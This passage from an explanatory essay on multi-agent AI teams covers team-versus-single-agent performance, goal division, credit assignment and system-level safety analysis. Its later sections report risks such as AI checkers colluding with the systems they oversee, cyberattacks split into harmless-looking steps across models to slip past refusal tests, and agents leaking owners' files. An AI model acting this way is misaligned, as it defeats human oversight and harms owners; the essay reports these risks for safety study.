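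Kim and colleagues call this rule their most robust finding, but the statistics they cite for it describe a different effect, that of the single agent's score by itself. This effect is positive, meaning that teams do well where one agent does well. The rule depends instead on how the benefit of extra agents shrinks as the single agent's score rises. The first effect clearly passes their stricter test, which allows for the fact that results from the same kind of task are not independent, but the second does not. The rule may still be right, but six kinds of task are too few to establish it.

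Three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, were a harder test of the equation on the web searches. It predicted that all three would do best in the hybrid design, with a success rate of 56 per cent. The hybrid teams achieved 39, 44 and 40 per cent, and each model did better in at least one simpler design. Working alone, the models completed 45, 36 and 34 per cent of the searches, while their best teams all reached 48 to 50 per cent. The best team therefore added 14 points for both Gemini models but only 3 for GPT-5.2, a difference that could not have been predicted from their general test scores, which were identical.

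Newer models may change the results further, because some teams fail for lack of skills that training could provide. In Anthropic's tests, groups of Mythos 5 usually pooled facts that groups of older models had left unshared. A stronger model also does more alone, which raises the standard its team has to beat. The models studied by Kim and colleagues and by Pappu and colleagues are no longer the most capable, so anyone who builds a team from current models will have to compare the team with its best member again.

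## Whether a team's goal can be divided among its agents

A designer who has to keep the same agents can still change each agent's goal. If the agents are robots or programs, the designer can set these goals directly, without having to pay or persuade anyone. The question is whether a team's goal can always be divided into individual goals that lead to an equally good result.

A team's goal can always be divided among its agents if the designer already knows the best plan, because each agent's goal can then be to carry out its part. For example, one rescue robot can have orders to search area A and the other to search area B. If the agents will see things that the designer can't foresee, the orders can be rules, such as "search B unless you see smoke there". The hard part is finding the best plan, or choosing goals that will lead the agents to find it themselves.

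### When no agent can do better alone

A designer can look for a plan by improving one agent at a time. The designer holds the other agents' decision rules fixed, finds the best rule for this agent, then moves on to the next, and stops when no change to a single agent's rule helps. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (Yüksel and Saldi, 2016) calls the result person-by-person optimal, and calls a set of rules team-optimal if no other set does better. A team-optimal set is always person-by-person optimal, but a person-by-person optimal set may not be team-optimal. In Hi-Lo, for example, sending both robots to B is person-by-person optimal and frees 6 people, but sending both to A would free 10.

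In 1962 Roy Radner found conditions under which every person-by-person optimal set of rules is also team-optimal. The team must be "static", meaning that no agent's action affects what another agent observes. The team's cost must also be smooth and convex in the agents' actions, where convex means that a compromise halfway between two joint actions has a cost no higher than the average of theirs. The result also requires some further technical conditions.

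Suppose two robots each lift one end of a table that has to rise 10 centimetres. If the ends are at heights x and y, let the cost be

2(x − y)² + (10 − x)² + (10 − y)²

The first term penalises tilt and the others penalise falling short. With the table on the floor, the best height for the first robot's end is 3.3 centimetres. The best height for the second robot's end is then 5.6, then 7.0 for the first, and so on up to 10, so improving one robot at a time reaches the best result.

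The cost has to be smooth as well as convex. If it uses distances instead of squared distances, it becomes 2|x − y| + |10 − x| + |10 − y|, which is convex but has a sharp crease where the ends are level. With the table on the floor, the cost is 20. Lifting both ends by a centimetre would lower it to 18, but lifting only one raises it to 21. Neither robot can lower the cost alone, so the table stays on the floor.

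Hi-Lo isn't convex, because a robot can't go halfway between A and B. Choosing at random doesn't help, because if both robots gradually raise their chance of going to A from 0 to 1, the average number of people freed first falls from 6 to 3.75 and then climbs to 10.

Radner's theorem is most useful when the agents see different things. Suppose the table has to move up or down by an unknown amount that averages zero, and each robot's sensor gives this amount plus an error that is typically just as large. The amount and the two errors are independent and follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. A robot that cared only about its own end should move it by half its reading. If both do this, and the unknown amount has a variance of 1, the average cost is 2. But the sensor errors then tilt the table, and the team does better if each robot moves its end by only a quarter of its reading, which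 lowers the average cost to 1.5. Neither robot can lower it further by changing only its own rule, so by Radner's theorem no other pair of rules does better. Each robot can therefore be given the individual goal of moving its end by a quarter of its reading, with no loss to the team.

### When one agent's action is another's evidence

In 1968, the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen gave an example of a team in which one agent's action does affect what another agent sees. Zhu and Başar (2026), in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*, analyse his example with its standard numbers. A quantity starts at a random value, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 5, and two controllers act in turn to bring it to zero. The first controller sees the starting value exactly. The second sees the value the first has left, but with a random error whose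 standard deviation is 1. The team tries to minimise the square of the final value plus 0.04 times the square of the first controller's change. The second controller's change adds no penalty, whatever its size.

| What the first controller does | Average cost to the team |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.962 |
| Brings the value all the way to zero | 1.000 |
| Makes the best change proportional to the value | 0.960 |
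| Moves a positive value to 4 and a negative one to −4 | less than 0.375 |

In the last strategy, the second controller only has to work out whether the value is 4 or −4, and it is wrong about three times in 100,000. The first controller's action both changes the value and sends a message to the second controller.

The controllers in Witsenhausen's example can get stuck in the same way as the players in Hi-Lo. One of the best proportional rules moves the value about 4 per cent of the way to zero. If the first controller follows this rule and the second responds as well as it can to what it sees, neither can do better by changing alone, even to a much more complicated rule. Yet they can cut the cost by more than 60 per cent if they change together. An engineer could easily prevent this improvement by giving the first controller a sensible-looking goal, such as bringing the value closer to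 zero, because the better strategy can move it further away, for example from 1 to 4.

The example meets Radner's other requirements, since the equations are linear, the costs are quadratic and the noise is normal. *Joint Communication and Control* (2024) traces the difficulty to the second controller getting a noisy view of what the first has done without knowing what the first saw. This makes the problem non-convex. If the second controller also knew the starting value, it could work out the current one and cancel it without adding to the cost. More generally, proportional rules are optimal in linear problems of this kind if any agent whose view depends on another's action also knows everything the other knew.

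Other problems in which agents lack this knowledge can still be easy. *On the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues, 2015) mentions the Gaussian test channel, a variant of Witsenhausen's problem with a different quadratic cost, where proportional rules are optimal. For Witsenhausen's original problem, mathematicians have proved that a best strategy exists, but nobody has found a formula for it.

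Engineers may not need an optimal strategy. *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?* (Grover and Sahai, 2010) studies versions of the problem in which the noise has a fixed limit. The cost of proportional rules could exceed the lowest possible cost by any factor, but strategies that round the value to one of a set of levels, as the two-point strategy does, always came within a fixed multiple of the lowest possible cost. Grover and Sahai also argue that the core difficulty remains even if the controllers get a separate channel for sending messages.

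With more than two controllers, the best way to divide the work can change abruptly as the variance of the starting value changes. Zhu and Başar added a third controller and restricted the first two to proportional rules. At a variance of 25, the lowest cost they found, about 0.90, comes from having the first two share the work. Below about 21.9, the first controller should do nearly everything, and above about 28.2, the first two should leave nearly everything to the last. A designer who assigns jobs for one variance may have to reassign them completely if the variance changes modestly.

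### How hard it is to find the best plan

These examples have only two or three decisions. When agents act repeatedly, each on its own partial view, the number of possible plans grows extremely fast. Suppose two agents each choose between two actions five times, and each sees one of two signals after every choice. An agent's plan must specify an action for each of the 31 sequences of signals the agent might have seen so far, so there are about 2 billion possible plans for each agent and more than 4 billion billion for the pair.

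A single agent with the same choices also has 2 billion plans, but it can work out the best action after each sequence separately, starting from the last step. A team member can't do this so easily, because its best action depends on what its partner will do, and the partner's action depends on signals the team member hasn't seen.

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that this difference is fundamental. They model the team as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), in which the agents' actions jointly determine how the world changes and what reward the team receives, but each agent sees only its own signals. Deciding whether any plan can achieve a given reward is NEXP-complete, even with two agents, and in the worst case the time needed probably grows doubly exponentially.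 For one agent with partial information, the problem is only PSPACE-complete, as it is for Pynadath and Tambe's teams that communicate freely.

Bernstein and colleagues proved their result by encoding a tiling puzzle as a planning problem. Each of two agents privately learns one position on a large grid and names a tile to go there. They avoid a penalty if their two tiles could belong to one correct tiling of the grid. Neither knows the other's position, so they can be sure of avoiding the penalty only by agreeing beforehand on a correct tiling of the whole grid. Revealing two positions on a grid of more than a million squares takes 40 steps, so a short planning problem can encode a very large puzzle.

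The difficulty lies in the team's problem, so a designer who gives every agent the team's goal still has to solve that problem or leave it to the agents. The theorem therefore doesn't show that individual goals are worse than team goals. It also concerns only exact solutions in the worst case, so a typical team may be easier to plan for.

Some restrictions make planning easier. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), the problem becomes NP-complete if each agent's actions affect only its own part of the world and its own observations, and the agents' observations together reveal the full situation. The agents then interact only through the team's reward. For example, two rescue robots might be unable to see or obstruct each other, while the team's reward depends on where both go. NP-complete problems are still hard in general, but researchers solve many large ones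 in practice. Giving the team a goal state to reach does not alone make the problem easier.

Other researchers look for approximate solutions. Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024), in *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\**, search for good plans over long periods and separately calculate an upper bound on what any plan could achieve. They calculate the bound by assuming that the agents periodically learn the true state of the world, which can only help them. If a plan rescues 14 people on average and the bound is 15, the designer knows, without finding the best plan, that it would rescue at most one more on average. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) covers problems where each agent may have thousands of possible observations but actions have predictable effects. Its method finds plans that no agent can improve alone, so it scales well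 but can still miss a better plan that requires the agents to change together, as in Hi-Lo.

### Three rewards for two robots

A designer can let the agents learn by trial and error instead of planning everything in advance. Each agent tries different actions and repeats those that bring it a higher reward. The designer then has to work out how much each agent contributed to the joint result, which is called the credit assignment problem.

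With the two original rescue robots, and 10 survivors in A and 6 in B, each robot could receive one of three obvious rewards. The first is the number of survivors found in its own area, and the second is the team's total. The third, the difference reward, is the team's total minus what the total would have been without that robot.

| Where the robots go | Own area's count | Team total | Difference reward |
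|---|---|---|---|
| Both to A | 10 each | 10 each | 0 each |
| One to A, one to B | 10 at A, 6 at B | 16 each | 10 at A, 6 at B |
| Both to B | 6 each | 6 each | 0 each |

If each robot's reward is its own area's count, a robot always gets a higher reward at A than at B, so both stay at A and find 10 people. With the team total as the reward, a robot whose partner is at A gets 16 by moving to B instead of 10 by staying. With the difference reward, it gets 6 instead of 0. Moving to B therefore raises either of these two rewards by 6.

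An agent's actions always rank in the same order whether they are scored by the difference reward or by the team total. The difference reward is the team total minus what the others would achieve without the agent. The agent can't change the amount subtracted, so any change in its actions changes its own reward and the team total by the same amount. The toll in Braess's road network similarly charges drivers for the delay they cause to others.

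Around 2000, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, then at NASA, set out two requirements for an agent's reward. The first, which they called factoredness, is that a change in the agent's actions raises its own reward exactly when it raises the team's result. The second is that the agent can learn from the reward, so the reward should depend strongly on the agent's own actions and only weakly on those of others. Rewarding a robot for the number of survivors in its own area fails the first requirement. Rewarding it for the team total meets the first but fails the second in a large group.

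Suppose many robots search separate sites, and luck makes each robot's count of people found vary with a standard deviation of 2. One robot is trying out two search methods, and the better one finds one more person on average. If the robot sees only its own count, it needs about 32 trials of each method before the expected gap is twice the typical error in its estimate. If it sees only the total for 100 robots, it needs about 3,200 trials of each, because the luck of the other 99 hides the effect of its choice. With 1,000 robots, it needs about 32,000. The difference reward removes the others' luck. Because the sites are separate, this reward equals the robot's own count, so the robot still needs only about 32 trials of each method.

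Sanjari and Yüksel (2018) describe a related theoretical problem in *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams*. In a team with infinitely many members whose goal is a good average result, no finite number of them can change the average, so even a terrible plan can be person-by-person optimal. Sanjari and Yüksel show that symmetry between the members, together with convexity and other conditions, can still be enough to find the true optimum.

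### What the difference reward can't do

The difference reward matches the team's goal only for changes that one agent makes alone, so it can rank each agent's own actions perfectly and still leave the team stuck at a choice that only a joint change would improve. In Hi-Lo, two robots at B free 6 people, and the total would be 0 if either were absent, so each gets a difference reward of 6. A robot that goes to A alone gets 0. The robots therefore have no more reason to leave B than they had when each was rewarded with the team total. The same holds for Witsenhausen's controllers at the best proportional rules.

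Agents that learn at the same time can also interfere with one another. If both robots are at A and both react to their reward of 0 by moving to B, each gets 0 again. A designer can usually prevent this by letting only one robot change its choice at a time.

Difference rewards don't generally add up to the team's result either. When both robots are at A, they find 10 people, but their rewards total 0. This would be a problem for Holmström's partners, who have to share out exactly what they produce, but the robots' rewards don't have to add up to the number of people they find.

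Requiring the agents' rewards to add up to the team's total can make the team do worse. The Shapley value, a well-known way to divide a total fairly, gives each member its average contribution over every order in which the members could have joined. Two robots at A get 5 each, because whichever comes first contributes 10 and the other contributes nothing. Suppose area B has 4 survivors instead of 6. A robot that moves there would raise the total from 10 to 14, but its Shapley value would fall from 5 to 4, so it stays at A. With the difference reward, its reward would rise from 0 to 4, so it would move.

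The designer also has to know what would have happened without the agent. This is easy for the robots if somebody knows how many survivors are in each area, and often possible in a simulation, but much harder in a hospital or a firm. Removing an agent may also make no sense. The table would tip over without one of the robots lifting it, so a designer might instead compare the result with what would have happened if that robot had held its end still.

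Sometimes the agents already have objectives, and the designer can only adjust them. *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals* (2025) gives conditions under which agents who follow their own objectives reach the team's best result, and it bounds how far from that result they can end up when the conditions fail. It also proposes a method for a leader who doesn't know how the agents will respond, which is to estimate their responses from past behaviour and use the estimate to choose better settings. The analysis leaves out randomness, which made the plain team total so hard to learn from.

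### Letting a program divide the value

Designers can use value decomposition, in which a program learns from the team's results how to divide the goal, instead of writing a separate reward for each agent. During training, the program has access to all the information and estimates how much each joint action is worth to the team by combining separate scores, one for each agent's own action. After training, each agent only has to choose its highest-scoring action.

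This works if the agents' separate best choices together make the best joint choice. Kyunghwan Son and colleagues named this condition individual-global-max in 2019. The scores can meet it without giving the right value for every combination of choices. The rescue robots meet it if the first robot scores A above B and the second scores B above A.

But a program can fail to find such scores even when they exist. In value-decomposition networks, which Peter Sunehag and colleagues introduced in 2017, the estimate of the team's result is the sum of the agents' scores. No scores can match all four totals for the two robots. If training tries each combination equally often and makes the squared errors as small as possible, both robots end up with a score of 7 for A and 5 for B:

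| Where the robots go | People found | Sum of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Both to A | 10 | 14 |
| First to A, second to B | 16 | 12 |
| First to B, second to A | 16 | 12 |
| Both to B | 6 | 10 |

Both robots then choose A and find only 10 people, just as they did when each counted its own area. A is the better choice on average across the partner's options, but the sum can't represent the fact that A is worse when the partner is already there. In a real system, the outcome also depends on which combinations the robots try most often.

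QMIX, from Tabish Rashid and colleagues in 2018, replaced the sum with any formula whose result never falls when an agent's score rises. This fits many more problems, but not those where an agent's ranking of its actions depends on what another agent is doing at the same time, as it does here. Son and colleagues' QTRAN and the later QPLEX relaxed this restriction. More flexible formulas can represent more problems, but they aren't necessarily easier to learn.

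No formula can make up for information an agent lacks. Suppose a message tells only the second robot which area holds 10 people, and the rubble again takes two robots to lift. The best joint choice is for both to go to that area, but the first robot cannot know which one it is. The designer has to let the robots communicate or accept a worse result.

### Training language models as a team

Researchers have begun to train groups of language models by similar methods. The models attempt a task many times, and training makes them more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that earned a high reward. In *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Shuo Liu and colleagues trained models to write or program together, giving them a single reward for their joint output. They argued that individual rewards encourage collaboration only if each agent's reward has a complicated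 design. After training, the models worked together efficiently and produced good answers.

Chanwoo Park and colleagues tried something between the two in *MAPoRL* (2025). Their models answered a question separately and then discussed it. The reward depended on whether the answers were correct, with additional incentives for correcting and persuading other models. Park and colleagues found that training models individually was not enough to make them collaborate well, but training them together improved their joint results, including on kinds of problems they had not trained on.

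A shared reward can also leave one agent doing almost all the work. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues studied pairs in which one agent plans and the other reasons through the problem. During training, one agent often came to dominate while the other, which they called "lazy", contributed very little. Unlike Holmström's partners, these agents lose nothing by working harder, so the cause must be in the training. Zhang and colleagues' remedy includes measuring how much an agent's contribution influences what follows, which is a form of credit assignment.

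A shared reward can be a weak signal of how much one agent contributed. Suppose, as an invented example, that the second agent solves 60 per cent of problems with a blank plan and 70 per cent with a good one. A planner that writes nothing still gets the full reward most of the time. From the shared reward alone, it would need about 180 attempts with each kind of plan before the gap was twice the typical error in its estimate.

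In *Stronger-MAS* (2025), Yujie Zhao and colleagues trained teams of agents by combining a reward for the team's result with a reward for each agent's own part. On tasks that require long plans, the teams succeeded 96 to 99.5 per cent of the time, compared with 14 to 47 per cent for a trained single agent. This is strong evidence that training a team can improve results on such tasks. It doesn't show how much each reward contributed, because the single agent differed from the teams in more than its reward.

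A designer could also use difference rewards with language models by rerunning the same task with one agent missing. A team of five would need six runs instead of one: a run with everyone and five that each leave out a different agent. Because the models' output is also partly random, the designer would have to repeat each run several times to separate an agent's contribution from chance.

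## Whether a system can be judged safe by testing its parts

A team of agents can succeed at 99 per cent of its tasks and still do something dangerous in the rest. Engineers have traditionally guarded against this by analysing each component and combining the results. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that safety is a property of the system and not of its components (a constitutive property, in von Bertalanffy's terms), so this method misses a class of accidents.

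### Accidents in which nothing breaks

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the traditional method, in which analysts assume that accidents happen because components fail, estimate how often each one fails, and combine the estimates. If a valve and its backup each stick once in 1,000 uses, and they fail independently, both will stick about once in a million uses. The method is sound if the components operate independently, behave in the system as they do alone, and form no feedback loops, and if analysts can study their interactions one pair of components at a time.

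Parts that are meant to fail independently can easily fail together. The maker of an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a system for clearing smoke, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered that system.

A battery did fail there, at least. Leveson is more interested in accidents where every component meets its requirements, and one of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. The lander's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs detected the ground. But the sensors also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded, well before landing. This was normal behaviour for the legs, but nobody put it in the software's requirements, perhaps because the software was not supposed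 to be running at that stage. The programmers had started it early to spread the processor's work more evenly. It registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. (The lander sent no data during its descent, so investigators had to infer this sequence as the most likely one.)

The legs unfolded properly, the sensors had the right sensitivity, and the software responded correctly to the signal it received, so making all three more reliable would not have prevented the crash.

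Leveson therefore treats safety as a matter of control, in which something has to keep the system within limits that its components would not keep to by themselves. If every airline chose the best times for its own flights, too many aircraft might try to land in Chicago at 5 pm. Air traffic controllers keep the aircraft apart, even though some get a worse route as a result. An inspector can't find out whether aircraft are far enough apart by examining them one at a time.

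### Four steps for two robots

Leveson's method for finding such dangers in advance is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Thomas (2020) says it can help anticipate dangers from flawed assumptions, missing requirements and interactions between systems, as well as software and human error.

The question of whether testing the parts can show that a system is safe applies to a team of two robots. A digger widens a passage through rubble, and a guide leads survivors out through it. The guide sends the message "hold" before it enters the passage and "clear" once it has left. The digger works only if the last message it received was "clear".

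In the first step, the analysts decide which losses they want to prevent, such as death or injury. They then list the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in a worst-case environment. One hazard is that rubble moves while someone is in the passage. A broken radio is only a possible cause of a hazard, and Leveson and Thomas warn that listing causes too early makes it easy to overlook other causes. Reversing the hazard gives the safety constraint that rubble must not move while anyone is in the passage.

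The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram showing who controls what and which information comes back. The guide controls the digger through its two messages, and the digger controls its own arm. Each controller bases its actions on a process model, its picture of the thing it controls, and Thomas (2013) notes that accidents often occur when this picture is wrong. The digger's picture of the passage comes entirely from the guide's messages. The diagram also shows that the guide gets no information about whether the digger has stopped.

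In the third step, the analysts go through each control action and ask how it could be unsafe. Thomas lists four ways:

| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| A controller omits a command needed for safety | The guide enters the passage without sending "hold" |
| It gives an unsafe command | The guide sends "clear" while a survivor is still in the passage |
| It gives a command too early or too late | The guide sends "hold" as it enters, when the digger's arm is already swinging |
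| It ends an action too soon or continues it too long | The digger stops obeying a "hold" after five minutes, but the survivors need eight |

The fourth step is to work out why each of these might happen. For the second row, suppose the guide leads two survivors out in single file. It leaves the passage first and sends "clear", and the digger starts work while the second survivor is still inside. Each robot did what its own designer specified and would have passed its own tests. The analysts can add a requirement that the guide count everyone out before it sends "clear". For the third row, they can require the guide to wait until the digger confirms that it has stopped.

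Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. This evidence is not independent, because Leveson developed the method and they refer readers to MIT's own workshops on it for some of the comparisons. Analysts also can't be sure that their list of scenarios is complete, since they could have gone through all four steps without thinking of people walking in single file.

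STPA also keeps part of the analytic view, even though Leveson criticizes decomposition. Analysts still take the system apart and examine one action at a time, but the pieces include the relations between components.

### Proving that the pair is safe

An analyst can answer that the robots passed because engineers tested them against the wrong specifications. With the right specifications, engineers can prove that the pair is safe by examining each robot separately. Computer scientists have been developing methods for doing this, called assume-guarantee reasoning, since the early 1980s.

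Let P be the property that rubble never moves while anyone is in the passage. Let A be the assumption that whenever anyone is in the passage, the last message the digger received was "hold", and that it arrived early enough for the arm to stop. The argument has three lines:

⟨A⟩ digger ⟨P⟩
⟨true⟩ guide ⟨A⟩
therefore ⟨true⟩ digger and guide together ⟨P⟩

The first line means that the digger has property P in any surroundings that satisfy A. The second means that the guide ensures A in any surroundings. If both are true, the pair has property P, and nobody has to run the two robots together to show this.

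In the example, the second line is false. An engineer could discover this by having two volunteers follow the guide through a passage, with no digger on the site. The same description fits the Mars Polar Lander. Its software was safe on the assumption that the leg sensors signalled only on landing, and tests of the legs alone could have shown that it was false. So the analyst can claim this accident as evidence too. But somebody would have had to write the assumption down, which meant thinking about the legs and the software together. The last step of STPA is one way to find such assumptions.

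The advantage of separate proofs grows with the size of the system. If ten components can each be in 1,000 states, the whole system can be in up to 10³⁰, far too many to check one by one. If the assumption for each component is simple enough, an engineer may need to check only a few thousand states at a time. Simon saw a less exact form of this benefit in near-decomposability, but here the interactions can be strong as long as someone can describe them.

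Proofs can go wrong when two components rely on each other. Suppose two robots carry a beam, and each guarantees to keep its end level for the next second if the other has kept its end level so far. If the beam starts level, it stays level, because each second's guarantee depends only on earlier seconds. But if two robots meet at a doorway and each guarantees to go through eventually if the other does, both can stand still forever without breaking their guarantees. Circular reasoning is therefore valid for some guarantees that nothing bad will happen, but it can fail for guarantees that something good will eventually happen.

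### When the parts learn or talk

Assume-guarantee reasoning works only if engineers state the assumption and the property precisely, and show that the component has the property in every environment that fits the assumption, not just in the ones they tried. They also have to know every way the components can affect each other, and the components must not change after the engineers examine them.

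An agent that keeps learning does not meet the last of these requirements, because its designer may have to repeat the proof after each change. Large neural networks also make the proof very difficult, so engineers usually have to settle for tests. If a language model keeps to an assumption in all of 300 tests, an engineer can be about 95 per cent confident that it breaks the assumption less than 1 per cent of the time in situations like those in the tests. But a model that breaks the assumption in 1 per cent of its messages and sends 1,000 messages a day will break it about ten times a day. Small risks also add up across a team. If safety depends on 50 agents each keeping to their own assumption, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, all 50 succeed only about 61 per cent of the time.

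The assumption is also harder to state when agents use ordinary language. "Hold" and "clear" each have one meaning once their designers have agreed on it. If the guide could instead write "nearly done here, go ahead when you're ready", an engineer would have to establish how the digger responds to that sentence and to countless others like it. The condition that messages be honest and contain no harmful instructions is easy to write down, but no program can check it reliably. Agents may also affect each other through shared files or message boards that the description omits.

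A reasonable assumption can fail when the surroundings change. Leveson and Thomas describe a rental company in Washington state that tried to prevent theft by having its cars disable themselves if they moved with the engine off. Drivers took the cars on ferries and switched off their engines. The movement of the ferries disabled the cars, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. The rental company could have tested its device on every road in the state without finding the problem. A company that releases an AI agent is in a similar position if it doesn't know which other agents its own will meet.

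One response is to make agents whose behaviour is easier to describe. Macmillan-Scott, Gavenčiak and colleagues argue in a position paper for building AI from agents with deliberately limited abilities, resources and opportunities to act, combined in ways that people can understand. This narrows what each agent has to assume about the others, though it also limits what each can do.

Another approach is to guarantee safety without relying on the agents. A sensor could count people in and out of the passage and cut the power to the digger's arm unless the count is zero. The digger would then be safe whatever the guide told it, as long as the sensor and the switch worked. Engineers can analyse a sensor and a switch far more thoroughly than a language model. It is harder to think of an equivalent switch for an agent that gives financial advice.

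### What tests of single models miss

AI developers mostly lack such proofs and rely on tests. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) object that developers build and test systems in isolation even though these will soon interact. The paper divides the resulting failures into miscoordination between agents with the same goal, conflict between agents with different goals, and collusion between agents that should compete.

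Their example of miscoordination is an experiment in which two language models had to clear the way for an emergency vehicle. The researchers trained one on the American rule of moving to the right and the other on the Indian rule of moving to the left. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the same models without this training. Each specialised model would do well in a test on its own country's rules. But the researchers chose rules that were bound to clash, so anyone who knew both could have predicted the result. The experiment shows how testing each model alone can mislead, but not how often real agents will have incompatible habits. It also used versions of GPT-3.5, an old model, and a newer one might respond to what the other driver was doing.

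Knowing the agents' habits would help less with another problem that Hammond and colleagues describe. Someone can break a cyberattack into steps that each look harmless and give them to different models. Every model may have passed a test of whether it refuses to carry out an attack, yet none refuses its own step, because that step looks harmless. The team then has a dangerous ability that the tests didn't detect in any member.

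Safety schemes in which one AI checks another can also fail as a whole, because they usually rely on the two having different objectives and stop working if the two cooperate. Hammond and colleagues wrote that researchers had hardly investigated how well such schemes resist collusion.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) examines society-wide harm through two detailed scenarios, one about an electricity grid and one about social welfare. In the first, trading agents might all react to prices in the same way or learn to keep prices high without any agreement. In the second, separate assessments of the same person could add up to a lasting score that affects which services they can get. Help Net Security's January 2026 article on the study, *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning*, emphasises that every agent in such a system may be operating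 as intended.

As a simplified example, suppose 1,000 households on a grid each have an agent that charges the car in the cheapest hour of the night. Each car draws 7 kilowatts, so demand jumps by 7 megawatts in that hour, which could overload the local network. A test of one agent in one house would show that it saves money and causes no trouble. If the agents spread the charging over seven hours, they would add only 1 megawatt at a time.

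Darius and colleagues constructed their scenarios to identify risks, so their study is useful, like the first and last steps of STPA, as a list of things to look for. A grid operator can't use it to estimate how likely any of those risks is.

### Changing the surroundings

If the danger lies partly in how agents affect one another, changing the conditions in which they interact may help. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) make this case with a story about 100 fishing boats. After a warning about whales, 90 turn back and 10 carry on fishing. The 10 come home with a catch and the others with nothing, so fewer captains may turn back next time. Bariach and Law fear that well-behaved AI agents will likewise lose out to those that behave worse, because agents don't yet have the laws, reputations and social norms that restrain people.

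They give two reasons why it isn't enough to align individual agents (make them act in accordance with human values). Aligned agents may not behave well as a collective, and some agents in any shared environment will not be aligned at all. The boats illustrate only the second reason. Someone who interviewed the captains one by one could have found the 10 who would ignore a warning, but might not have learned how the other 90 would change after seeing the results.

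A harbour authority could discourage this without changing anyone's values by imposing a fine, which works like the toll on Braess's drivers. If a day's fishing is worth $1,000 and a patrol catches one boat in four, a fine of more than $4,000 makes ignoring the warning unprofitable on average. For AI agents, Hammond and colleagues suggest measures such as secure ways of communicating, the ability to undo an agent's actions, and identifiers that show who owns each agent. A fine deters an agent's owner only if the owner can be identified.

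Bariach and Law want people to invest as seriously in these conditions as in aligning agents, though they agree that training safe agents is still essential. Their essay gives no evidence about how much either investment would achieve.

### Why test the parts anyway

Testing agents one at a time still has practical advantages. It requires fewer tests, since 20 agents need 20 sets of tests but can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. It is easier to repeat, because the tester can give the old and new versions of an agent the same tasks without changes in other agents' behaviour affecting the results. When a test fails, the developer also knows which agent to work on.

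Some dangers, including most of those in *Agents of Chaos*, can arise with just one agent. If an agent will hand over its owner's files to any stranger who asks, a developer has no reason to wait for a team test to find that out. A system with an unsafe part can sometimes be safe, as when a switch cuts the power to a dangerous digger, but someone has to know about the danger before fitting the switch.

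Testing groups of agents is also difficult for reasons that have little to do with cost. Hammond and colleagues point out that these tests have the same problems as single-model tests, such as models having seen the questions in training. Developers may also be unwilling to share unreleased agents with competitors, so a government body might need to arrange joint tests.

Tests with scripted partners offer some of the benefits of both. Anthropic used scripted scouts to measure how an agent copes with false reports. This tests a relation between agents but needs only one real agent. A tester could also send the digger a "clear" while a dummy is in the passage. Such tests can find only the interactions that someone thinks to script.

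### Finding the agent at fault

If a team fails despite this testing, its developer has to find out what to repair. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do this. They collected 184 failures from 127 teams of language-model agents. Three experts read the records and marked the agent most responsible for each failure and the step at which it made its decisive error.

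An error counts as decisive if correcting it, and then continuing correctly, would have turned the failure into a success. If several errors are decisive, the earliest counts as the cause.

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of having a model search the records: reading the whole record at once, going through it one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly deciding which half contained the mistake. The methods named the right agent at most 53.5 per cent of the time and the right step at most 14.2 per cent. In a hand-built system with five specialised agents, the best method found the right step 8.77 per cent of the time. Some methods did worse than random guessing, and even the reasoning models OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek R1 were not accurate enough to be useful. These models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current ones may do considerably better.

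The task was hard for people too. The three experts spent 84 hours on the 184 failures, or nearly half an hour on each, and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their judgements. They agreed on the final answers only after discussion. Often several agents had made mistakes, and the experts had to decide which was the most serious.

The low accuracy doesn't show that the failures belonged to the teams as wholes and not to any one agent, because a single wrong figure in a long record can be hard to find even if one agent is entirely to blame for it. But the definition of a decisive error does hide some cases of shared blame. Suppose one agent looks up the wrong date and another, whose job is to check dates, lets it through. Correcting either error would have saved the task, but the definition attributes the failure to the first agent because it acted earlier.

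Fault is harder to assign with the two original rescue robots. When the second follows the first to area A, sending either one to B would have fixed the result. If both moves count as errors, the first robot is at fault under the rule about the earliest error, although A was a good choice when it set off. An engineer can repair this team by changing the second robot's rule, without deciding which robot was at fault.

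Courts can't always avoid the question so easily. *Multi-Agent AI is Outpacing the Liability Frameworks Built for Single-Agent Systems* (Srinivasan, 2026) considers one company's agent passing work to a second company's agent, which then calls on a third company's. If the combination causes harm, there may be no person who chose it, and the first company may not know which agents took part. A California law in force since January 2026 prevents a defendant from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but Srinivasan points out that it doesn't settle which of the three companies is responsible.

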